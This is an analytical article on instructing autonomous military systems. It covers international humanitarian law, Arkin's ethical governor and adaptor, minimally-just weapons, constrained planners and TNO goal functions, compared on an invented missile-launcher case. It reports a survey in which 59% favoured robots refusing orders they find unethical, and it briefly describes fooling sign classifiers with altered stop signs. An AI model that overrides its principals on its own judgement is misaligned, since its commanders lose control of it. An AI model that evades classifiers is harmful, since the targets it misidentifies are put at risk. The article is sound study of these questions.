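# Governing the ethical and effective behaviour of intelligent military systems

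## What a military system must be told before it acts

Armed forces increasingly use machines that choose some of their own actions. Some warship guns, once switched on by a crew, detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and some uncrewed aircraft search an area of land for enemy radars and dive on the ones they find. Nobody can correct such a machine at every step, so people have to decide beforehand what it should achieve and what it must not do. Engineers, lawyers, philosophers and officers have proposed several ways of writing these instructions, including rules that veto certain attacks, formulas that weigh one goal against another, and documents that a commander signs before the mission. All of them have to fit the same body of law and the same chain of command.

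Intelligent military systems include more than weapons. Jan Maarten Schraagen, who edited *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), lists uses in logistics, maintenance, training, cyber security and intelligence analysis. He also says armed forces want machines that can act alone because nobody can steer them remotely under water or where an enemy jams the radio.

### Intelligent systems, autonomous weapons and software that advises

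An intelligent system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses among actions and carries them out within tasks people have set. In a 2019 article in the journal *Militaire Spectator*, Elands, Huizing and three colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO argued for this term over "autonomous system" because many readers take "autonomous" to mean that a machine sets its own goals, whereas manufacturers, owners and operators set those goals within a legal framework. Their definition also requires an intelligent system to accept certain kinds of control from particular people in predefined roles.

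An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, a definition close to the one in the United States directive on the subject. In *Target profiles*, Moyes (2020) divides the process into stages. Sensors produce data, software analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the analysis meets certain conditions. This all happens within a set time and space, without human involvement. The Israeli-made Harpy works this way. Its operators launch it into a designated area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals. If it finds a match, it dives at the radar, but it aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

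Intelligent military systems and autonomous weapons overlap only in part. The Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship that sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without attacking anything, is an intelligent system but not an autonomous weapon. In *Bounded Autonomy*, his chapter of the 2024 volume, Schraagen describes the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, naval guns developed in the 1970s without any AI. Operators set limits such as speed and angle of approach, and the gun then fires at whatever falls within them, including friendly aircraft. These guns meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon. An anti-vehicle mine more or less meets it too, and the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) lists such mines in *What are LAWS?* among older weapons with autonomous functions.

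Schraagen discusses a stricter definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, under which a weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. He takes this to mean that the weapon must learn, and objects that the definition would exclude every current weapon and describe only future ones that no responsible commander would accept. The wording requires less than that, since it makes a weapon's ability to rewrite its own rules optional. His practical point still holds, because a definition that excludes the weapons now in use does not address their effects.

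Governments have chosen the lower bar for autonomy. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) meets in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It adopted a report with a working characterisation of these weapons on 4 September 2026, as its chair told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech-recognition software, he stated for the record that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. He also distinguished a particular group of targets that people have picked out, such as one enemy formation, from a category of targets within which the machine finds its own. A weapon that searches a category counts as autonomous even though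 people defined the category.

Schraagen doubts that guided missiles and Harpies differ fundamentally, since people programme the target parameters in both. He would describe both as having "bounded autonomy" and treat the difference as one of degree. That is fair as a description of the engineering, but the difference is larger for the person who launches the weapon, because the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as the news outlet Anews put it in November 2026.

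Software that only advises belongs to neither category. A decision-support tool may rank targets or estimate damage, but a person chooses the target and orders the attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, puts the dividing line at target selection. The line is clear in law but less so in practice. Armed forces have already automated part of collateral damage estimation, and the designers of those programmes decided which information to use, which to treat as noise and how to express uncertainty. An officer who sees only the final estimate relies on those choices without having made them, so advisory software needs careful instructions too.

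Officials often describe human involvement by whether a person is "in the loop" (approves each attack), "on the loop" (watches and can step in) or "out of the loop" (the machine acts alone). Elands and colleagues object that these phrases assume exactly one human, who either is or is not part of an unspecified control loop. Nobody is in the Harpy's loop after launch, for example, but before launch lawyers and officers classed active hostile radars as lawful targets, engineers assembled the signal library, someone set how closely a signal must match it, and someone else chose the search area. Schraagen compares looking only at what happens after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error that the whole hospital's way of working produced.

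His comparison is limited because hundreds of people may have shaped a strike without any of them having judged that particular strike, given the people who were nearby. Whether someone must make that judgement is a legal question.

### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what anyone may attack. It binds people, whatever technology their weapons contain. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, places the obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". An instruction to a machine is therefore one way a person meets, or fails to meet, their own duty.

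The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, names distinction, proportionality and precautions among the principles that any use of force must satisfy. Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are practical steps to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose their weapons and methods with civilians in mind. Where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

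A machine can distinguish some military objectives from civilian objects more easily than others. Missiles, tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how people use them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again before the strike arrives. A machine relying on a stored picture of the bus could not detect the change. Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature.

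Before an attack, someone or something has to establish that the object ahead belongs to a category of lawful targets. Sari divides verification, a duty under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the classified object is the one about to be hit. He notes that rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class, but the attacker must still establish whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. People can do the legal classification of the category before take-off, but if the machine finds its own target, only it can confirm that the object belongs to that category.

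Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether people must judge the lawfulness of every strike before activating an autonomous weapon. On the ICRC's view, as Sari reports it, people must make this judgement themselves and cannot delegate it to a machine. The attack begins when someone activates the weapon, and at that moment the user must be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its period of operation, will be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can complete this judgement in advance, because proportionality depends on the actual target and its surroundings, and at activation there is no actual target yet. If the law reserved every such judgement to people, he argues, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw.

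How much they disagree depends on where the weapon operates. Alongside its demand, the ICRC calls for tight limits on target type, area and duration, and if these are tight enough, a person can make the judgement in advance. Its December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, observes that existing autonomous weapons mostly attack missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, often under human supervision. The crew of a naval gun on the open sea can answer most of the questions it raises before switching it on. The disagreement becomes serious when the target can drive into a street where there are civilians. The earlier judgement may then no longer fit the facts, and the proportionality rule does not define "excessive" as a number that a programmer could enter into the machine.

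### From government to commander to operator

The law sets the outer limit on the use of force, and governments usually set a narrower one for each operation through rules of engagement. These are orders from political and military authorities that state when and how their forces may use force. When a government approves a mission, it sets the strategic goals with the military authorities and attaches the rules of engagement as constraints. The commander receives both and turns the goals into effects to achieve and actions for operators to carry out. In NATO's parallel procedure for choosing targets, political guidance defines which sets of targets anyone may consider. Staff officers then find candidates, test the intelligence and check that each is a lawful objective, and operators positively identify the target just before the attack.

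Elands and colleagues at TNO observe that rules of engagement often leave cases open, so people at lower levels have to interpret them, sometimes under heavy time pressure, and may feel uncertain or uncomfortable about the ethical decisions that fall to them. A pilot ordered to take reasonable care to spare civilians, for instance, still has to decide what to do about a building that may be empty. The researchers infer that the legislature should make these judgements, which goes slightly further than their observations support. The observations are a good reason to settle more questions before a mission starts, but who should settle them needs a separate argument, since a parliament knows less than a commander about any one battlefield.

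They also find that commanders seldom quantify how actions and their effects contribute to mission goals. A commander uses judgement to translate the goals into tasks, and the staff then tend to measure effort (sorties flown, munitions dropped) and lose sight of what it achieved. The evidence for this is thin, as it comes from a single 2015 article in an air-warfare newsletter. The contrast with machines is more solid. An experienced officer can fill in the missing links between an order and its purpose, but a system that picks the best action by calculation cannot start until someone has stated how each action and its effects bear on the goal.

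The number of people involved also makes it hard to say who is responsible for an outcome, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Complex operations split control into many smaller processes, some of them automated, and hardly anyone can follow what each contributor added or how the contributions affected one another. Schraagen, drawing on research by Merel Ekelhof, notes that the targeting process may occupy hundreds of people for months. Elands and colleagues conclude that armed forces already struggle to achieve meaningful human control, even without intelligent systems. Meaningful human control requires people to keep enough control over a system to be responsible for what it does. Elands and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion, since TNO works on intelligent systems for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, and problems with current practice make their own proposal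 look better. But the problem of many hands also counts against their proposal, because a new machine brings its designers, testers and data suppliers into the process.

Elands and colleagues ask for behaviour that is both ethical and effective. A weapon that never fires would never harm a civilian, but it would fail at every mission, and the people the mission was meant to protect would suffer. The TNO researchers worry about a human version of this failure, in which moral pressure on commanders and operators leads to over-cautious decisions. An instruction can just as easily produce the opposite error, because a system that scores only destroyed targets will disregard the people beside them. Whoever gives the instruction has to state the aim and the limits together, and decide what happens when they conflict.

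### The launcher beside the building

An invented case, with invented figures, allows the proposals to be compared on equal terms. An uncrewed aircraft has orders to find and destroy a mobile missile launcher that threatens a town. It finds the launcher, which then stops beside a building. There is a 20% chance that the building holds ten civilians; otherwise it is empty. The radio link then fails, so the aircraft cannot ask for instructions. It can strike now, with a 90% chance of destroying the launcher. It can wait for the launcher to move away from the building, which lowers the chance of destroying it to 60%. Or it can break off the attack. If the launcher survives, the expected number of deaths in the town is five.

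Suppose also that the aircraft has identified the launcher correctly, that a strike now would kill anyone in the building, and that a later strike would endanger no other civilians. Striking now would then cause 0.2 × 10 = 2 expected deaths in the building and, because the launcher survives one time in ten, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in the town. Waiting would lead to 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected deaths in the town.

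| Choice | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected deaths in the building | Expected deaths in the town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 90% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Wait | 60% | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Break off | 0% | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Waiting comes out best on this count. But striking now would be better than waiting if the chance that the building is occupied were below 15% instead of the estimated 20%, so a small error in the aircraft's estimate could reverse the answer. The averages also don't show that an immediate strike has an 80% chance of killing nobody in the building and a 20% chance of killing ten people.

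The total in the last column is not the legal test either. The launcher is a military objective by nature, so the aircraft may target it. Proportionality then weighs the expected harm in the building against the military advantage of destroying the launcher, and the danger to the town counts, if at all, as part of that advantage. The duty to take precautions favours waiting if that is feasible. Without radio contact, the aircraft would have to decide in flight whether a 60% chance is an acceptable substitute for a 90% chance, a question on which lawyers could disagree even with time to consider it beforehand.

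Sari sees three ways to design a weapon for situations that require a legal judgement after launch. The machine can hand control back to a person, make the judgement itself, or disengage. This aircraft cannot hand back control because its link has failed. To make the judgement itself, it would have to assess proportionality, which Sari writes is widely agreed to be beyond current systems. Disengaging is the least technically demanding option, but he warns that it considerably reduces military usefulness. For this aircraft, it means leaving the launcher intact, with five expected deaths in the town.

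## Rules that block an unlawful action: Arkin's ethical governor

An aircraft that has lost its radio link needs a way to stop itself from making an unlawful strike. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began designing one in 2006 with funding from the United States Army. His ethical governor is a software component that sits between the program proposing an attack and the weapon, and it blocks any attack that would break a stored rule. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits.

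The grant was $300,000 over three years, according to the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, which added that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system. Arkin set out the design in a 2007 technical report and a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He wanted to test the idea that robots could eventually behave more humanely in war than soldiers do. One of his reasons for this idea is that soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, whereas a robot doesn't need to protect itself. In the 2007 report, he described his first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision", a passage reprinted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008).

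### Nothing forbids it and something requires it

The governor works with two kinds of stored rule. Prohibitions come from the law of armed conflict and from the rules of engagement, and obligations come from the rules of engagement alone. For a proposed use of force *ρ*, the test is:

- every active prohibition is false of *ρ*, and
- at least one active obligation is true of *ρ*.

A single prohibition is therefore enough to stop an attack, and an attack that no rule forbids still goes ahead only if a rule requires it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is inadequate. If the mission orders must state which targets the machine has to engage, people can later trace the use of force to whoever wrote and accepted those orders.

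The test is stricter than the law, which allows a commander to attack a lawful target without a specific order. It is also more rigid, because once an attack has passed every check, the system must fire unless a person intervenes. A pilot may hold fire because something about the scene seems wrong, but the governor can do so only if someone has written a rule for it.

### From proposed strike to veto

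In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe a prototype of the governor they built in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. The process begins when the aircraft's controller, the software that selects its actions, proposes an attack. In the demonstrations, the controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so the governor had attacks to block.

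An evidence module then turns sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the orders permit attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". The certainty of the target's identification must also exceed a threshold that people set before the mission. If it doesn't, the aircraft may manoeuvre for a better look. The module re-evaluates every statement for each new proposal.

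Next, an interpreter compares the statements with the stored rules. Long-term memory holds the rules drawn from the law, because they rarely change, and short-term memory holds the mission's rules of engagement. Each rule has a plain-language description for people and a logical formula for the machine. The interpreter tests the prohibitions first and then looks for an obligation.

An attack that has not been ruled out goes to the collateral damage estimator, which starts with the most effective weapon and searches for release positions that would destroy the target. It discards any position that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected collateral damage. In the prototype, a 500-pound guided bomb had a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy but endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet.

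The estimator compares the remaining damage with the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows high damage. If the damage is too great, the estimator tries a less effective weapon, and it blocks the attack when no weapons remain. Arkin and his co-authors made up all these values for the demonstration.

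Finally, a gateway to the weapons either allows the attack or blocks it. If the attack is blocked, the governor reports which rule it would have broken to the planning software and the operator, so that either can look for another approach.

### The cemetery and the convoy

In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that American forces had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Arkin and colleagues recreated the event in the simulator. The simulated aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the controller proposed an attack. The governor blocked it because the target was close to a cultural landmark, which triggered a prohibition.

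The formula in that rule is broader than the text stored beside it. The text prohibits attacks on cultural property, but the formula blocks an attack on any identified target near cultural property. A commander who had read only the text might expect the aircraft to destroy a tank parked across the road from a museum, but the aircraft would not fire. Here the error makes the aircraft more restrained, but a translator could just as easily write a formula that is narrower than the law.

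In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out the attack, and an obligation required the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The estimator rejected release positions that would have damaged either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi. The governor allowed the strike because the researchers had rated targets in this area at 2 out of 5, and a table they had made up permits low collateral damage at that level. A stricter table would have protected the taxi.

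These simulations show that the components work together and that the software can apply a rule and report its reason. They do not show whether a real aircraft would recognise a funeral, because the researchers assumed that targets would be identified accurately. The researchers also did not compare the governor with soldiers, so they did not test Arkin's idea that robots could be more humane. In the cemetery case, people had already reached the same decision without a governor.

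### Restricting weapons after unexpected harm

The governor acts before a strike, and a companion component called the ethical adaptor acts afterwards. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the adaptor as a model of guilt, though they stress that "guilt" is only the name of a variable and that the robot feels nothing.

After each strike the aircraft compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. If the observed damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor raises the guilt value. Criticism from operators can raise it too. The adaptor switches off each class of weapon once the value passes that class's threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. The value cannot fall during the mission. Only an operator's override or a review after the mission can restore the weapons.

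In the worked example, an uncrewed helicopter drops a guided bomb, expecting no civilian harm. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. Each civilian death counts for 1. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows count for 50 per step of underestimation, and excess damage to buildings counts for 25 per step. The adaptor multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

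0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

This exceeds the threshold for guided bombs, so the helicopter must use Hellfire missiles against its next target. That strike kills more civilians, the value reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still fly reconnaissance.

Arkin and colleagues admit that they chose the numbers arbitrarily, and argue that some mechanism for laying down arms is better than none. That is a fair defence of the principle, but the adaptor's guilt value depends more on how far the harm exceeds the prediction than on the harm itself. An aircraft that correctly predicted many civilian deaths would add no guilt from its own assessment. The multiplier also drops to 0.5 for important missions, so the same mistake adds less guilt. In the example, the adaptor disarms the helicopter only after civilians have died on two occasions.

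### Who signs for the mission and the override

Before a mission, a program called the responsibility advisor takes the operator through the rules. The operator enters a name, military number and date of training, and selects a mission that a commander has approved. The advisor then displays each obligation to use force, with related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept each one individually. It also displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

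People can also override the governor's decision. To permit a blocked attack, two people must send separate coded authorisations, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The advisor shows them the rules they are about to break and reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can stop an attack, and no prior explanation is required. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overriding a prohibition and suggest that designers might leave the option out.

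The design treats an override as a switch that reverses whatever the governor has decided, which is hazardous if the decision changes. An operator might use the override to stop a strike that the governor has permitted. If new evidence then leads the governor to forbid the strike, an override that is still on would permit it. To prevent this, the software would have to cancel the override whenever the governor's decision changed.

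*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) summarises for the army a survey in which 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical participant was a well-educated man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Even in this group, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations.

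There is little evidence for the advisor itself. In the feasibility test, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared on the screen. Later experiments were to test whether real operators would obey the law more often. Operators who see the same boxes before every flight may also stop reading them. The signature records who accepted responsibility, but not whether that person could foresee what the machine would do, which is the problem behind the responsibility gap. Arkin and his co-authors try to limit this problem by preventing the system from changing its ethical rules through learning during a mission.

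### The launcher under the governor

In the invented case from the first section, the aircraft has identified the missile launcher, and its orders give it an obligation to destroy the launcher. Whether a prohibition also applies depends on the rules written before take-off. A rule against striking near any building that may contain civilians would stop the attack, but a rule protecting hospitals and cultural property wouldn't, because the building is an ordinary one.

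If no prohibition applies, the estimator must classify the expected damage as low, medium or high. A strike would kill two people in the building on average and ten at worst. Suppose the designers count two deaths as medium damage and ten as high, and the commander rates the launcher at level 4. The governor permits the strike if it uses the average and forbids it if it uses the worst case. If the commander rates the launcher at level 5, the governor permits the strike either way.

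If the governor permits the strike, it happens immediately, although waiting would lower the expected deaths from 2.5 to 2.0. The estimator compares weapons and release positions for an immediate attack, but never considers attacking later. A veto might lead to the better result by chance. If the planning software responds by following the launcher, the governor can approve a new proposal once the launcher has moved away from the building. If the software resumes its route instead, the launcher survives and the expected deaths rise to five. The two-person override can't be used because the radio link is down.

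### Missing rules, conflicting rules and wrong facts

Critics of rule-based systems object that nobody can write a rule for every situation. The governor partly addresses this by never firing unless an obligation applies, so the mission loses a target if someone forgets to write an obligation. Forgetting a prohibition is more dangerous. If nobody wrote an exception for convoys carrying prisoners, "Engage enemy convoys" still applies to them, and the only remaining safeguard is the damage estimate, which may not include people the sensors cannot detect.

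Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) argue in *Embedded ethics* that a machine relying on moral rules alone cannot decide what to do when those rules conflict. Arkin's governor can always decide, because prohibitions always outrank obligations and holding fire satisfies every prohibition on the use of force. But it does so only by treating holding fire as harmless. In the launcher case, people in the town may die because the aircraft did nothing. To account for such deaths, a designer needs a way to compare harms, such as a goal function combined with fixed red lines.

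Proportionality raises a harder problem because the estimator does two jobs. It searches for the least harmful way to destroy a target, a calculation in which a computer may well consider more options than a pilot could. It also decides whether the remaining harm is excessive, which requires judgement. In the prototype, someone makes that judgement when filling in the table, before the aircraft has found a target, so Sari's objection to judging proportionality in advance applies here too. The table is better than a pilot's private sense of what is acceptable in two ways: lawyers can inspect it, and every aircraft applies the same standard. Duncan MacIntosh argues more broadly that robots could apply law without human bias, exhaustion or weakness of will. But a mistake in the table would affect every aircraft that used it.

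The most serious practical objection concerns perception. If the software mistakes a wedding for a gathering of soldiers, the aircraft will attack it even if every later step works as designed. Arkin and colleagues conceded in 2012 that accurate identification was beyond the technology of the day in most situations. They expected machines to become better at this than people eventually, because of faster processing, a wider range of sensors and more networked data than a person could absorb. The work in *Communications of the ACM* and the army reports includes no field test of that expectation.

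*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* usefully objects that critics treat reliability as one simple measure. The same objection limits what supporters can claim, because a system that recognises warships well on the open sea may still fail to recognise a wounded soldier in a town. The governor's rules protect anyone who has surrendered or can no longer fight, but only if the sensors detect this.

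Better sensors would not satisfy critics who object to machines selecting and attacking targets at all, as Owuamanam (2026) does in *The machines must not choose who dies*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. On this view, a governor improves how a machine makes a choice that no machine should make.

### Turning rules of engagement into code

The governor needs rules of engagement in a form that a computer can evaluate. Arkin's format records each rule's origin, whether it is a prohibition or an obligation, whether it is active, its meaning in words, and its logical formula. Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility both to the people who write the rules and to those who translate them for the machine. They point out that badly worded or communicated rules have already contributed to soldiers' deaths and violations of the law, even when the readers were humans, who can ask what an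 order means.

Arkin has since returned to the subject with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, under a contract numbered for the 2025 fiscal year. The first legal requirement he lists for autonomous weapons is military necessity, which means that the use of force must offer some military advantage. Once this requirement is written as code, the system still needs a judgement about whether a particular attack meets it. A sensor can detect that a vehicle has stopped, but not whether destroying it would bring an advantage. In the 2009 prototype, a person supplied that judgement as a number from 1 to 5.

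### Weapons that refuse only protected targets

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz (2018) describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" system, one that reasons about everything the law and the rules of engagement allow. They think such a system invites fatal errors, especially where interests conflict. They propose instead a "minimally-just" weapon that leaves the choice of target to people and the normal targeting process. It aborts the attack only if it detects something clearly protected that the planners did not expect, such as a red cross, a protected site or a signal of surrender.

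Galliott and Scholz have in mind accidents such as a missile hitting a Red Cross facility, or a guided bomb hitting a bridge as a passenger train crosses it. An enemy might paint a red cross on a military vehicle to escape attack, but they reply that this is already illegal and that the Red Cross could help to expose false sites. They add that the weapon reacts only to unexpected symbols, so it won't abort because of a false marking that planners already know about and have dealt with.

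An enemy might also fool the image recognition. In one experiment, researchers marked stop signs to look worn, and a classifier labelled every one as a 45-mph speed sign. Galliott and Scholz cite a later experiment in which a detector, which must find a sign in a scene before identifying it, recognised the altered signs every time. This answers that attack, but they acknowledge that the general question needs more research.

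There is a stronger case for early use of their proposal than of the full governor. It adds a check to strikes that people have already approved, so if the weapon fails to detect a red cross, the result is the same as with an ordinary weapon. The main drawbacks are false alarms, which let lawful targets escape, and the risk that planners become careless because they expect the weapon to correct their mistakes. The check would not help with the launcher, because the weapon would not abort for an ordinary building with no protective marking.

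### Planning with the constraint built in

Later researchers kept Arkin's separation between the task and the ethical rule but moved the rule into the planning stage. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) call the governor "myopic" because it considers only the immediate action. This criticism of the governor is fair, but Arkin's wider architecture can make a new plan after a veto.

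Their planner compares whole policies, where a policy states what the system will do in every situation it might reach. It uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each result of each action and a reward for each result. The planner looks for the policy *π* with the highest expected reward *V*, but considers only policies that satisfy a moral principle *ρ*:

maximise *V*(*π*), subject to *ρ*(*π*) being true

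The principle is kept separate from the reward, so no amount of success at the task can justify breaking it. The paper defines the "price of morality" as the largest loss of expected reward, across all starting situations, caused by obeying the principle.

One of their principles forbids any action with even a small chance of leading to a forbidden state. For the launcher, suppose the designer forbids states in which the aircraft's own strike kills civilians, and the reward is the chance of destroying the launcher. The planner then waits instead of striking immediately, which lowers the reward from 0.9 to 0.6. If the designer also forbids deaths in the town, no option is allowed, since the launcher may survive whatever the aircraft does. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and advise the developer to reconsider it.

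They tested the method in driving simulations, where it met the moral requirements they had set. In a user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and needed less time with it than when they altered the decision model directly. Neither test involved weapons. The basic model also assumes that the system has complete information about its situation, but the aircraft lacks information about whether the building is occupied. A more complex version can represent that uncertainty, but somebody must still supply the probabilities.

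Another of their principles allows some harm, provided that the total expected penalty stays below a set tolerance. If each expected death in the building or the town counts as one point, striking now has a penalty of 2.5 and waiting has a penalty of 2.0, so a tolerance of 2.2 allows only waiting. A tolerance of 3 allows both, and the planner then strikes at once because an immediate strike is more likely to destroy the launcher. The difference of half an expected death no longer affects the choice.

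## Weighted goals: the TNO goal function

A goal function is a formula that scores outcomes by several weighted goals, so that a system can choose the action with the best score. Unlike a fixed tolerance, it lets even small differences in expected harm affect the choice. Researchers at TNO have based their proposal for instructing military machines on a goal function.

Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018), in *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, start from the objection critics raise to rule-based systems, that there are too many combinations of circumstances and actions to write a procedure for each. They would have people state how good each possible outcome is and let the machine work out how to achieve good outcomes. Their goal functions may include rules, constraints and moral values as well as practical aims. The machine would also have to monitor its own condition to cope with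 unexpected events, and understand people well enough to explain its performance to them.

Elands and colleagues illustrate the idea with a self-driving car. The passenger wants a quick and comfortable journey, while society wants safe roads and little pollution. Each goal has a weight, and the car picks the route and driving style with the best weighted total in the current traffic. They argue that a military machine should decide as qualified people would in the same situation if those people had enough time and the relevant information.

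### One function from the legislature, another from the commander

The military version has two layers. The legislature writes the ethical goal function, which expresses society's legal and ethical values, including the laws of war. Preferably, its form suits any operation. The commander writes the mission goal function, which scores outcomes for a single mission. The commander bases it on the strategic goals from above and must keep it within the ethical goal function and the rules of engagement.

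Commanders now usually describe a desired end state, such as "the launcher is destroyed", and plan towards it. In a mission goal function, destroying the launcher is instead one of several terms, weighted by how much it matters compared with the others.

If a mission starts before an ethical goal function exists, Elands and colleagues would let the commander write the ethical part too, perhaps under time pressure, and have the legislature evaluate the choices. This exception would matter a great deal at first, since a legislature would need years to produce a function that commanders could rely on. Choosing the weights is itself a research problem, which Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) have tackled for automated vehicles in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*.

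### From sensor readings to the commander's veto

During a mission, the system first uses its observations to estimate the current state of the world, including its own state. It then predicts how each available action would change that state. Because an action can have several possible outcomes, such as a shot hitting or missing, the system has to predict each outcome and its probability.

The goal function gives every outcome a value. An aggregation rule, such as the average, combines those values into a single score for each course of action, which may consist of several actions in sequence. The system selects the course with the best score and explains it to the commander, who approves or vetoes it. While the system carries out the plan, it reports a prediction of how well it will achieve the goals. The commander or an operator can abort the mission if the system performs far below expectations,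 or if a fault makes it act against its goal function.

The commander can also ask the system before the mission about situations that might arise. In the launcher case, this is the only useful chance to ask, because the aircraft loses its radio link before it can show anyone a plan. If nobody asks about a launcher beside a building, the commander learns what the aircraft does in that situation only after the strike.

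TNO's accountability scheme complicates the veto by requiring people who intervene against a plan derived from the goal functions to justify themselves, possibly to judicial authorities. An officer with a vague doubt about a plan therefore has a reason to let it proceed.

### Keeping the goal apart from the method

Elands and colleagues separate what the system should achieve from how it achieves it. In many conventional systems, programmers embed the objectives in the code that solves the problem. Changing an objective then means rewriting the software, and the manufacturer ends up deciding questions of value that belong to the legislature. With a separate goal function, the legislature can change the weights and engineers can improve the navigation software independently.

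*Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*, by Aliman, Kester and colleagues, develops this division of labour, which requires software in which designers can combine any goal with any level of problem-solving ability. *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) gives planners based on Markov decision processes as an example. The division of labour requires only that one such design exist, which is a more modest claim than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and final goals can vary freely across all possible agents.

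The separation also makes it possible to forbid the system from changing its own goals. If it could rewrite the function, it could replace the weights set by the legislature. Elands and colleagues add that outsiders must not be able to change the function either, and suggest that blockchain, a shared record that is hard to falsify, might prevent tampering.

They also want states to publish their ethical goal functions, so that courts, allies and campaign groups can examine them. *The folly of trolleys*, a paper from the American think tank Brookings, calls for similar scrutiny of autonomous vehicles, including transparency about how their mathematical models trade one value against another. Publishing a goal function is better than leaving values hidden in a manufacturer's code, but it also lets an enemy read the function.

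### Scoring the launcher

For the launcher case, a simple goal function might be:

*U* = 10 × *P*(launcher destroyed) − *w* × (expected civilians killed by the strike) − 1 × (expected deaths in the town)

Here *U* is the score and *P* is a probability. The commander sets the 10 points for destroying the launcher. The legislature sets the weights on deaths, which are *w* for each civilian the aircraft kills and 1 for each person who dies in the town because the launcher survives.

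| Choice | Score with *w* = 1 | Score with *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 9 − 2 − 0.5 = 6.5 | 9 − 6 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Wait | 6 − 0 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 0 − 2 = 4 |
| Break off | 0 − 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 − 0 − 5 = −5 |

The aircraft strikes when *w* is 1 and waits when *w* is 3. The choice changes at *w* = 2.25, where the two scores are equal (8.5 − 2*w* = 4).

With *w* = 1, every death weighs the same, but the aircraft strikes even though waiting would lead to fewer expected deaths. It strikes because destroying the launcher earns 10 points. Without those points, the aircraft would wait for any *w* above 0.75. If the launcher also threatens troops or other towns, destroying it has a value beyond the lives already in the formula. But if the commander awarded the points to protect this town, the formula counts the same benefit twice.

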